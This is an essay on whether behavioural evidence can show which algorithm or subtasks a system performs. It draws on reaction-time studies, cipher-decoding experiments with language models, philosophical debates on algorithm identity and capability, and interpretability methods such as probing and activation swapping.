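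Even the five stages do not strictly follow from correct answers. There are 187,300 ways to list between one and six different digits in order, so a table with 1,873,000 entries could give the correct lever for every combination of list and test digit. A machine using this table would go straight from the digits to a lever, with no separate stages for identifying a match and reaching a verdict. The five stages are a plausible first hypothesis about people, partly because nobody thinks they have memorised such a table.

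In a second paper, *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, Rumana warns against building one solution into the description of a task. David Marr described how cells in the retina might find the edges of objects by smoothing the image and locating points where the rate of change in brightness peaks. Engineers later found edges in other ways, so a description of the task has to allow for those too. Marr also inferred the retina's task partly from what its cells do, and then inferred how the cells are connected partly from that task. An AI evaluator who assumes that a benchmark requires certain steps, and then credits successful models with those steps, risks similar circular reasoning.

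### Townsend's objection

Sternberg's interpretation was that people check every digit and that they do so one at a time. In the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend challenged the second claim by showing that a parallel search, which makes all the comparisons at once, can produce the same response times as a serial search.

Suppose a serial searcher takes 38 milliseconds per comparison on average. The times follow an exponential distribution, so an unfinished comparison is always equally likely to finish in the next millisecond, however long it has already taken. A parallel searcher starts all six comparisons together but divides a fixed capacity among them, so each runs at a sixth of the serial speed. On average, the first one finishes after 38 milliseconds. The searcher then divides the full capacity among the remaining five, and the next one finishes 38 milliseconds later on average.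 After *s* comparisons the average total is 38*s* milliseconds, as in the serial search, and the full distribution of total times is also the same.

The equal slopes still favour an exhaustive search in this example, because a parallel searcher that stopped when the matching comparison finished would again need only (*s* + 1)/2 completed comparisons on average. The response times are also evidence against a parallel search in which every comparison runs at full speed, because each extra digit would add less time than the one before. They don't show whether people compare digits one at a time or divide a limited capacity among all of them.

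Townsend and others went on to design experiments that can sometimes separate serial from parallel processing. One method slows each of two comparisons separately and then both together. Suppose each comparison normally takes 40 milliseconds and the experimenter can slow it to 60. A serial searcher takes 80 milliseconds with neither slowed, 100 with one slowed and 120 with both. A parallel searcher whose comparisons run at full speed takes 40, 60 and 60, because the two delays overlap. But if the parallel searcher divides a fixed capacity between the comparisons and never leaves any of it idle, its total time depends only on the total amount of work, so it takes 80, 100 and 120, the same as the serial searcher. The method also assumes that slowing one comparison does not affect the work needed for the other.

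Pylyshyn also did not think that response times alone could identify an algorithm. In the dispute about mental images, the psychologist Fred Attneave had concluded from response times that a rotating image must pass continuously through intermediate positions. Pylyshyn (1979) rejected this conclusion because a propositional model could produce the same times.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises another difficulty by arguing that response times can favour one computational theory over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. If the brain could carry out the same step in physically unrelated ways, some fast and some slow, the number of steps would not predict the response time. The paper concludes that mental algorithms have to be studied together with the brain. Timing can still be useful, but anyone who relies on it is also assuming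 something about the hardware.

### A language of 100 sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans (1981) looked for signatures in how people learn and lose abilities. He imagined a language of 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. If *a* refers to John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) compares two theories of what a speaker of a language of 100 sentences knows. One has a separate axiom for the meaning of each sentence. The other has an axiom for each name and each predicate, and combines them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so nobody can choose between them by asking a speaker what the sentences mean.

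Evans treated the theories as claims about what causes a speaker's understanding. According to the first theory, the speaker has 100 internal states, one for each sentence. According to the second, the speaker has 20 states, each of which helps explain their understanding of ten sentences. Every sentence involves two states, one for its name and one for its predicate.

The theories therefore make different predictions about learning. Suppose a learner knows which words are names, and a teacher explains ten sentences that together contain every name and every predicate once. A learner with 20 combinable states could then understand the other 90 sentences, while a learner with 100 separate states would understand only the ten it was taught.

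The two accounts also predict different patterns of loss. A speaker with combinable states who forgets what *F* means should lose all ten sentences containing *F* at once. If the speaker instead had 100 separate states and ten failed at random, the chance that the lost sentences all shared a name or all shared a predicate would be about 1 in 870 billion. One clear case of such a loss would be strong evidence against 100 states that fail independently.

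Wright agreed that such evidence would be highly significant. Evans thought an account of the speaker's nervous system would settle the matter, but Wright thought this gave neurophysiology too much authority, because patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the nervous system to accept. Wright's main objection was that the evidence does not justify attributing axioms about meaning to the speaker. A theorist could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single physical state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of tacit knowledge, but a less serious one for research on subtasks, which needs only the claim about shared causes.

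Wright also noticed that the theory with combinable axioms has 21 axioms, although Evans had described only 20 states. Besides the axioms for the ten names and ten predicates, the theory needs a rule that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property that the predicate expresses. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, explains how Martin Davies compared this theory with a variant that has no separate rule, where each predicate's axiom includes instructions for combining the predicate with a name.

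Forgetting a single word has the same effect under both theories, so Davies looked at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose a speaker discovers that joining *F* to a name makes a statement about the past, so that *Fa* means John was bald. A speaker with one shared rule will revise it and reinterpret all 100 sentences. A speaker with ten separate sets of instructions will reinterpret only the ten sentences that contain *F*, and will need nine more revisions to change the rest.

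Davies preferred revision to loss because of an imaginary counterexample. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each row and each column has its own nutrient, and a cell fails if it lacks either of the two it needs. When a row's nutrient runs out, the speaker loses ten sentences that share a predicate, although no state represents the meaning of that predicate. The calculation of 1 in 870 billion does not apply to this speaker, because the 100 states do not fail independently. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether revision avoids the problem, since someone might invent a similar mechanism that produces the right pattern of revision. The doubt is reasonable, but each such mechanism is a specific hypothesis that testers can test for.

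### Does retraining count as a behavioural test?

Researchers could apply Evans's test to a language model by training it further on ten sentences of an invented language and then asking about the other 90. They would not need to look at the model's weights. But the training would change the weights, so the answers before and after training would come from two different input-output mappings.

A test that retrains the model uses evidence from a larger mapping, whose input includes the training examples and whose output is the retrained model's answers. Two models could give identical answers to every question before retraining and still differ in this larger mapping, just as two speakers of Evans's language could understand the same 100 sentences but differ in how they would learn new words. The test is still behavioural, since it requires no internal evidence, but it evaluates how the model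 learns as well as its present input-output mapping. The sceptic can therefore accept the result and still maintain that the present mapping alone does not determine which subtasks the model performs.

Transfer after retraining is also ambiguous, because the training might have created combinable states that the model did not have before, especially if it involved many examples. A failure to transfer, like the one Thomm and colleagues found, could mean either that the model does not use the separate steps when it does the whole task or that this kind of training is bad at connecting them.

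Testers can avoid changing the weights by teaching the new words in the prompt. If they tell a model that "zop" means "bald" and it correctly interprets "zop" with ten different names, they have sampled only its ordinary input-output mapping. The result shows that the model can combine a new predicate with familiar names, but not that it uses the same process for sentences it has seen thousands of times, whose meanings it might have stored whole. To test for loss, testers would have to damage the model, for instance by disabling some of its connections. If they choose which ones to disable, they are intervening on the model's internal workings.

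### Subtraction errors

Wrong answers can be informative without retraining. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described a way to diagnose children's subtraction procedures from their mistakes. They broke correct subtraction into small procedures, then created faulty versions by replacing one or more of these with a wrong variant. For each child, they looked for the version that reproduced the child's answers, including the wrong ones. Many mistakes that looked careless turned out to follow a consistent but faulty procedure.

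One fault in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another is to borrow ten for the units column without reducing the tens column.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 − 23 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | 57 | 53 |

The first problem needs no borrowing, so it reveals neither fault. The second shows that something is wrong but not which fault is responsible, because both lead to 45. Only the third distinguishes them. In two-digit problems that require borrowing, the two faults give the same answer exactly when the lower units digit is five larger than the upper one. A test made up of such problems could detect every child who has either fault without showing which one the child has, so the choice of problems matters as much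 as their number.

If a child answers twenty well-chosen problems exactly as the first fault predicts, the child is very probably working column by column, because a child who had memorised whole answers would be unlikely to make mistakes that fit this pattern by chance. But the answers don't show how the child subtracts within each column. To subtract 1 from 8, the child might count down from 8 or remember the answer, and both would give 7.

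Mistakes are harder to interpret in language models than in children, because the models may have memorised human mistakes from their training text. Testers can reduce this problem by using long numbers, whose sums are unlikely to appear in that text.

### Signatures in animals

Researchers who study animal minds cannot ask their subjects how they solved a problem, and one success usually has several possible explanations. In 2022 Alex Taylor and colleagues proposed that these researchers should test for signatures, such as characteristic errors, biases or limits, instead of only recording success and failure. They also proposed that researchers could study AI systems in the same way.

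Experiments on how animals compare quantities illustrate the idea. An animal that chooses the larger of two piles of food might estimate the amounts, or it might keep track of each item. Estimation depends on the ratio between the piles, so 8 against 16 should be about as easy as 4 against 8. Tracking works only up to about three or four items, and beyond that it fails even when the ratio is large. Choosing three items over two fits both explanations, but a series of choices across many sizes and ratios can distinguish them. Researchers have looked for comparable signatures in networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, and in language models that decode simple ciphers.

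### The cipher experiments

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to *a* after *z*. Rot-13, which uses a shift of 13, turns *stay* into *fgnl*. The obvious way to decode it is to move each letter back 13 places. This method works equally well for every message, and for any other shift if the number is changed.

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models behave as if they decode in this way. The researchers predicted that the models would not, because training to predict the next token should make them favour probable text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They used sentences from a news service as high-probability messages. They replaced some words with unlikely alternatives to make medium-probability messages, then shuffled most of the words to make low-probability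 ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, correctly decoded 51 per cent of the high-probability messages and 13 per cent of the low-probability ones. Any errors would rule out perfect letter-by-letter shifting, but the pattern of errors also counts against letter-by-letter shifting with random slips. The low-probability messages contain the same words as the medium-probability ones in a different order, so a procedure that treats each letter separately should decode both equally well, but GPT-4's accuracy rose with the probability of the message.

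McCoy and colleagues explained the pattern with Bayes's theorem. The most probable message given a coded text is the one that maximises P(code | message) × P(message). For a shift cipher, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second should make no difference. If the model estimates the first factor imprecisely, several messages remain possible and the second factor favours the most ordinary one. In one message, names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed".

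Under this explanation, letter shifting could still be one of several subtasks. GPT-4 might have shifted the letters imperfectly and then chosen likely words where the result was unclear. It might also have recognised whole coded words. The experiment rules out algorithms that ignore the probability of the message, but many algorithms that use it remain possible.

The second signature was that accuracy depended on the size of the shift. Rot-13 is popular on internet forums for hiding puzzle solutions, and it is more than a hundred times as common online as rot-12, which is no harder to decode. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3 per cent for every other shift. Given a sentence about a professor encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When GPT-4 answered directly, it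 was evidently not using a procedure that works for any shift. Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it was also unusually accurate at 13.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, came closer to the kind of test that Taylor and colleagues recommended. They first predicted the pattern of accuracy that several ways of decoding would produce. Perfect symbolic reasoning would always succeed. Noisy reasoning, in which each step may go wrong, would become less accurate as the shift grew. Memorisation would produce high accuracy for common shifts, and probabilistic reasoning would do better when the answer was a likely word.

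They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, seven-letter words in all 25 shifts and asked them to decode one letter at a time in writing. All three models showed a mixture of the patterns. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but it rose again between 20 and 25, as if the models could also move forwards through the alphabet. A shift of 25 requires 25 steps back but only one step forward. Accuracy jumped at 13, even though that shift requires the most steps for a system that can go in either direction. It was also much higher for real words such as "mariner" than for strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 per cent, depending on the probability of the answer.

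Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models combined memorisation with a noisy and probabilistic form of reasoning. The jump at 13 and the advantage for real words support the claims about memorisation and probability. The evidence for small steps through the alphabet is weaker. A model might have stored the relations between nearby letters more reliably than those between distant ones, because people mention neighbouring letters together more often. It would then also do well on shifts close to 0 or 26 without taking any steps. To separate these explanations, testers would need a case where the number of steps and the familiarity of the letter pairs predict different results.

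### Later models

A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the test with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It was often much more accurate than the earlier models, but it showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 47 per cent for the least probable messages and 92 per cent for the most probable. It did about equally well on rot-13 and rot-12 with the most probable messages, but better on rot-13 with less probable ones. Its hidden reasoning was also longer for rot-12, even where accuracy was almost the same, and the length of reasoning can serve as a rough measure of time.

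*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the same tendency in GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. The coded text "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, decodes to the meaningless "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second word correctly, so it could shift letters, but it replaced the first with a similar English word. One example cannot establish how often this happens, but a random error would be unlikely to produce an English word.

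Instructions can also change the result. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate prompts that include a strategy for the task. These prompts improved accuracy more for uncommon shifts than for common ones, possibly because they explained how to continue from one end of the alphabet to the other. A signature therefore characterises a model together with its instructions, since the same weights may use one procedure after a bare question and another after a detailed prompt. McCoy and colleagues also noted informally that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did much better, and in that case the code may do the shifting.

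As models become more accurate, testers have fewer errors to study and need harder problems. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 sorted ordinary lists of words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When they used only words beginning with *i*, so that the first letter was no help, o1 did substantially better in the more common alphabetical order. Dai and Fan take a similar approach in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asking models to count repeated symbols until the models fail. They aim to distinguish models that apply a rule repeatedly from models that only imitate the results.

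Testers who push a system until it fails must assume that it uses the same algorithm on hard problems as on easy ones, as psychologists do when they overload people's memories. But a person may recall the answer to 7 + 8 and work out 4,687 + 2,958 column by column, so errors in the longer sum would not show how the person does the shorter one. Testers can check for a switch of algorithm by increasing the difficulty gradually and looking for a sudden change in accuracy or timing, but they might see none if the two algorithms have similar error rates.

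## The view that there is no further fact beyond what a system can do

Sceptics and designers of signature tests disagree about whether a system's outputs can reveal which algorithm it runs, but both assume that there is a fact to reveal. A third view is that once people know what they can do with a system, there may be nothing left to discover about what it is "really" doing.

### The mutual-reduction criterion

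An undated forum post, *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*, turns this view into a general criterion. The post criticises remarks such as "the model isn't writing poetry, it's just predicting tokens". According to the criterion, if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask whether a machine is really doing one or the other.

Task X reduces to task Y if, for every machine A that performs Y, some machine B can perform X by interacting with A, and together they use little more of any resource than A uses to perform Y. The resources can be computational, such as time and memory, or physical, such as energy and money. The author prefers the physical version, partly because it also covers tasks that change the world without processing information.

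Multiplying and squaring are a small example. Squaring reduces to multiplying because B can give a multiplying machine the same number twice. Multiplying reduces to squaring because

*ab* = [(*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²] / 4.

To multiply 47 by 38, B uses a squaring machine to find the squares of 85 (47 + 38) and 9 (47 − 38). It subtracts 81 from 7,225 to get 7,144, then divides by 4 to get 1,786. The extra work is small, so the criterion implies there is no point in asking whether a machine is really multiplying or just squaring.

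The requirement that the method take little work matters because a multiplying machine can also be used to add. To add 47 and 38, B can multiply 10^47 by 10^38 and count the 85 zeros in the result. But to add two 20-digit numbers this way, B would have to write out numbers with up to 10^20 digits.

The post's main argument is about what people mean when they say a machine does something. A phone running Google Maps only displays pixels, but people say it finds the shortest route because they can use it to find one with very little extra work. The author adds that a computer's physical state does not determine what it computes, since the same string of bits can stand for an integer, a word or a date. The author concludes that anyone who accepts that a computer multiplies matrices is already relying on how people can use it, and so has no reason to deny that it recognises dogs.

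The criterion does not support that example. Nobody could efficiently multiply two arbitrary matrices by showing pictures to a dog recogniser, so the two tasks do not reduce to each other. The example depends on the simpler idea that a machine does whatever people can easily use it to do.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on the post objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. When they match only partly, distinguishing "doing X" from "doing Y" can be useful, because one description may predict the system's behaviour in unusual situations when the other does not. The author replied that all such descriptions have limits. A desktop computer can't multiply matrices inside the sun's corona, or add numbers with 10^200 digits, but people still say it multiplies and adds, because they have normal conditions in mind. The author added in another reply that such statements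 become "more true" as the machine succeeds more often, in more environments and against more hostile inputs.

A commenter answered that the real disagreements concern cases between the ordinary and the extreme. Godot, a video game engine, reproduces the typical appearance of light in many scenes but uses shortcuts that correspond to nothing in the physics of light. Calling it a light simulator would mislead someone who wanted to know how a scene full of odd reflective materials would look. The author can accommodate this case by appealing to degrees, but must then give up the claim that the question is meaningless. The question becomes how far the match extends, and knowing the shortcuts could help answer it.

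In another objection, a commenter pointed out that before machines could play chess, people expected it to require general strategic thinking that would be useful in many other areas, but programmers succeeded with algorithms that worked only for chess. The commenter concluded that it isn't absurd to say a chess program is not really thinking strategically. Someone replied that nobody claims chess programs think strategically, and that the silly claim would be that they aren't playing chess, just searching through possible moves.

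The reply is correct about the criterion, because playing chess and general strategic thinking do not reduce to each other. But it does not answer the objection. People had inferred a subtask, general strategic thinking, from success at chess. They were wrong because another algorithm could play chess without it, and they could not have discovered this mistake by applying the criterion.

A third commenter found a loophole in the definition of reduction. If someone copied a poem out of a book while the poet Rainer Maria Rilke wrote a different poem beside them, the two together would expend little more effort than Rilke alone. Copying would therefore count as reducing to writing, although Rilke contributed nothing to the copy. The author had already pointed out that writing does not reduce to copying, since a photocopier cannot write poetry, and this is enough to distinguish the two tasks.

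The loophole is more serious for tasks that take similar amounts of computation. Suppose one machine sorts a thousand names and another adds a thousand numbers. B could ignore either machine and do the other job itself with about the same amount of computation, so each task would reduce to the other, and it would be meaningless to ask whether a machine sorts or adds. The definition needs to require that B's own work is small compared with doing the whole task unaided. The remark about "very little overhead" suggests that this was the intention.

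### Does the criterion apply to subtasks?

Two machines can multiply by different methods. One uses long multiplication, so for 47 × 38 it computes 376 and 1,410 and adds them. The other uses the formula above with a table of squares, so it looks up 7,225 and 81. Multiplying and squaring reduce to each other, and people can use either machine for both. But only the second machine produces 7,225 on the way to 1,786. This is an ordinary difference that remains even if nobody should ask which machine is "really" squaring.

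The criterion compares whole tasks and applies only when they reduce to each other, so it cannot settle whether an adding machine carries, even if we treat reporting whether the units column carries as a task in its own right. That task reduces to addition, because B can compare the last digit of the sum 85 with the last digit of 47 and conclude that there was a carry, since 5 is less than 7. But addition does not reduce to reporting the carry, because a machine that reports only the carry from the units would leave B to do nearly all the work of adding two 20-digit numbers.

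Showing that one task reduces to another also does not establish whether a machine uses column addition or partial sums. Both algorithms perform the same task, and every task trivially reduces to itself, so the reduction shows only that both algorithms add.

The argument about bits is more relevant. If a physical state does not determine whether a string of bits stands for an integer or a date, it may not determine whether some state stands for a carry either. However, a state can stand for a carry only if it tracks the carry on every input and the rest of the computation depends on it. Nothing in the machine with two rods and a scale meets both conditions.

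The author made a similar distinction in the discussion. Some people describe a language model as a simulator whose probabilities are a weighted mixture of those of many possible characters. The author treated whether a model has this structure as a technical question, and the answer might differ between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The author meant the criterion to help only with the conceptual question of whether such a structure would justify the word "simulating".

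Researchers can also study what models can do without taking a position on whether there is a further fact. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, proposes treating a prompt with a blank, such as "translate English to French: …", as a way of obtaining a function from a model, which takes whatever fills the blank and returns the model's response. Schlangen calls this a "least commitment" view. He leaves open whether the model retrieves a function it already has or constructs one from the prompt, but lists this as a question for research rather than dismissing it as meaningless.

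### When are two programs the same algorithm?

The idea of an algorithm raises a deeper doubt about subtasks. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no such definition exists.

One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. A third version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller. For 50 and 18, all three give 2.

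| Version | Numbers computed from 50 and 18 |
|---|---|
| Remainders | 14, 4, 2 |
| Subtraction | 32, 14, 4, 10, 6, 2, 2 |
| Nearest multiple | 4, 2 |

People call all three the Euclidean algorithm, although they compute different intermediate numbers. Blass and colleagues also give reasons to distinguish them. For example, the subtraction version is slower, but a child who has not learned division can use it. The difference between the subtraction and remainder versions may also disappear in a more detailed description. If a simple machine represents each number as a row of strokes, it would naturally divide by repeated subtraction, so the remainder version becomes the subtraction version.

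They also argue that the answer depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a program has to compute *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) is a long string of characters. It could compute and store the whole string before applying *h*, or it could start on *h* and run *g* again each time *h* needs a character, without storing the rest. In their example, storing the string takes time proportional to the length of the input but needs a lot of memory. Recomputing characters needs very little memory, but the time grows with the square of the input's length. An engineer with a small device would treat these as different algorithms, while someone with a large computer and short inputs might regard the difference as a detail.

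This example is relevant to subtasks because *g*(*x*) is the intermediate result. The program that recomputes characters produces every character *h* needs, but never contains the whole string at once. Whether it performs the subtask *g* depends on whether performing *g* means having the complete result at once or producing its parts when needed.

Their final argument concerns chains of small changes. Blass sorts exam papers alphabetically by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting every paper in its place, and then merging the stacks in pairs. With 64 papers, this is the standard method called mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and another standard method, insertion sort, if a single stack holds all 64. A slight change in stack size hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. A definition of the kind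 Shore wanted must be transitive: if A is the same algorithm as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. Under such a definition, either mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, or there is a sharp boundary at some arbitrary stack size.

### What depends on the description

Blass and colleagues make a strong case that no single notion of "the same algorithm" suits every purpose. A claim such as "these two models add in the same way" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how much detail the description of the process should include. But it doesn't follow that all answers are equally good once that level of detail is specified.

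A machine that uses the nearest-multiple version may or may not compute 14 when given 50 and 18. The table lists only the result of each complete step, so it does not include 14. A more detailed description might show that the machine first finds the ordinary remainder, 14, then keeps 18 − 14 = 4 because it is smaller. Another machine might go straight to 54, the nearest multiple of 18, and subtract 50. We can choose to describe only the complete steps or also the operations within them, but whether those operations include computing 14 depends on the machine.

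A vague boundary also leaves clear cases on either side. We can tell that a program with stacks of one paper merges papers, and that a program with a single stack does not, without deciding exactly when mergesort becomes insertion sort. Likewise, it may be unclear whether partial sums involve carrying, but adding with rods clearly doesn't.

Some descriptions are also more useful than others. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. A list of every arithmetic operation in a neural network would specify the computation completely, but on this account it would be too detailed to be informative as an algorithm. If a short description in terms of digits and carries also fits, people can learn something from it that they would otherwise have to work out from the list. A network might have no such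 short description, and then the question of which subtasks it performs may have no helpful answer. We would have to discover this by studying the network, because it does not follow from the meaning of "algorithm".

### Harding and Sharadin on capabilities

Evaluators more often ask whether a model can do something than what it is really doing. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". More precisely, there must be some background conditions, such as a particular prompt wording, under which the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They do not assume that models have intentions.

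The condition about trying excludes coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct but does not show that it can add. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for such cases. If an output is directed at addition, it should change when testers replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when they replace "+" with "plus". A model that repeats 57 fails the first check. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 may say 57, but it will probably fail the second.

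A model can also try and fail. The program that adds each column without carrying answers 75 to 47 + 38 and 76 to 48 + 38, however the questions are worded, so by this test it is trying to add. However, "adding columns and ignoring carries" explains its outputs better than "adding" does. If evaluators therefore decide that it wasn't trying to add and discard its wrong answers, those answers no longer count against it. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but the example shows that their account depends heavily on judging which explanation is best.

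On their account, a capability does not depend on one particular method. They imagine Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised only the vases in the test, his success is not evidence of a general ability to detect forgeries. But if he has memorised every Ming vase, or uses a rule of thumb that works for all of them, they think it fair to say that he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a machine with a complete table of two-digit sums can add two-digit numbers, even though it never carries a digit.

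This does not commit Harding and Sharadin to the view that there is nothing beyond behaviour. They let evaluators define success in terms of a model's internal states, for example by requiring the model to represent a particular property of the input or perform a particular kind of computation. An evaluator could therefore test for "adding by carrying" as a separate capability. They also accept that their behavioural test cannot distinguish capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that researchers may need to intervene on a model's representations to find the best explanation of an output.

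### Ability-based and model-based understanding

The same division appears in debates about whether AI systems understand anything. Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish two main families of accounts in *Machine understanding* (2026). On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, while on model-based accounts it consists in internal properties, such as a representation of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Either kind can also include requirements about a system's history or subjective experience, and hybrid accounts require both abilities and internal properties.

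Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances. EQUATION ignores air resistance and calculates *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION 76 per cent. A scientist who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who treats performance only as evidence of internal structure may prefer EQUATION, because it captures the relation between time and distance. The two scientists can agree on every fact about the systems and still disagree about which one understands more.

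An ability-based account can also rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP if it counts success on new questions, since LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table. But this ranking depends on the table being incomplete. If the table covered every time anyone could ask about, and its entries matched the formula, the two systems would have the same abilities, and only a model-based account could rank one above the other.

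Model-based accounts also face a difficulty, because an internal representation might have no effect on what a system does. Chen and colleagues note that people might hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if that person regularly misapplies it, even if their brain encodes it. Claims about subtasks already exclude representations that don't affect behaviour.

Someone can therefore hold an ability-based account of understanding and still believe that there are facts about which subtasks a system performs. On that account, the completed LOOK-UP would understand falling objects just as well as EQUATION, but only EQUATION would square the time.

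## The view that only looking inside can settle it

According to a fourth view, a claim about a subtask is a claim about a cause inside the model, so the evidence must come from inside the model too. A model adding 47 and 38 performs the carry only if some internal state records it and changing that state alone would change the answer. Testers who control only the inputs cannot change that state alone. They can replace 38 with 32, which removes the carry, but this also changes the problem, and every correct method then gives 79. Researchers with access to the model's activations can alter the state suspected of recording the carry while keeping both numbers the same.

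People who hold this view agree with the sceptics that outputs alone cannot show which algorithm a model uses, but they think evidence from inside the model can. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. They conclude that behavioural evaluation cannot identify the mechanism.

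Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, are more cautious. They warn that a language model may match people's scores on a reasoning puzzle while using different representations and search strategies. But they think that evidence from many related tasks, and from comparisons between models, can strengthen a claim about mechanism, and they describe interpretability as a secondary route. Their caution seems right. Changing the inputs never isolates the carry, so behavioural evidence for it is indirect, but such evidence can still be useful, as it is to astronomers, who learn about causes they cannot manipulate.

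### Decoding, deletion and swapping

Researchers use several methods to study internal states, and the methods support claims of different strength.

Researchers decode a quantity by training a probe, a separate and usually much smaller program, to predict it from the model's activations. For addition, they could record the activations on thousands of sums, label each sum by whether its units column carries, and train the probe on some of the sums. If the probe then predicts the carry correctly for the rest, the activations contain enough information to work it out.

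Decoding the carry from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare decoding to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. Any model that adds has to take in the two units digits. If its activations record how large they are, a probe can add them and check whether the total reaches ten. Even the simplest probes can do this, since it takes only a weighted sum and a threshold. The probe could therefore report the carry correctly even if the model looks up every answer in a table.

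Researchers use ablation to test whether a component matters: they disable some neurons and see what the model gets wrong. If it now answers 75 instead of 85 to 47 + 38, but still answers 73 to 42 + 31, those neurons probably contribute to carrying. However, Millière and Buckner explain that networks usually spread information about one quantity over many neurons, and that one neuron often helps to encode several quantities. Disabling a neuron can therefore disturb much more than the step under study. Networks also contain redundant parts, so removing a component may have no noticeable effect even if it normally contributes.

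A more selective form of deletion removes information instead of neurons. To remove grammatical number, for example, researchers train a probe to tell singular from plural nouns and erase the direction in the activations that the probe relies on. They then repeat the process, training each new probe on what is left. If the model then makes more mistakes, it was probably using the information.

Swapping goes further, because it replaces a state with another that the model itself produced. Researchers save part of the model's activations on one input, insert them while it runs on a different input, and see how the answer changes. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. Decoding tests only whether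 the state carries the information, whereas a swap makes the state wrong about the current input to test its influence on behaviour.

Researchers studied a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never received a picture of the board, but probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to fit a different position, the model's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly. This is evidence that the model works out the state of the board and uses it to predict moves. The probes alone would not have shown that the model uses this information.

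### Swapping the carry in 47 + 38

Suppose a model adds by columns, and researchers think they have found the state that records the carry. They run the model on 42 + 31, which has no carry, and save that state. They then run the model on 47 + 38. It adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1. Before it adds the tens, they replace the carry state with the saved one. The tens column becomes 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, so the model should answer 75 instead of 85.

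The hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer, and swapping other states should give other answers.

| State in 47 + 38 replaced by its counterpart from 42 + 31 | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The carry | 75 |
| The finished units digit | 83 |
| The total of the units column | 73 |
| The units digit of the first number, before any adding | 80 |
| The units digit of the second number, before any adding | 78 |

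An answer of 75 is informative because other procedures do not readily produce it. A model that uses partial sums has a state for the units total, 15, but no separate state for the carry. Replacing 15 with 3 gives 70 + 3 = 73. A model that looks up its answers in a table has states for the digits. Because the tens digits are the same in both problems, replacing any combination of digits can give only 73, 78, 80 or 85.

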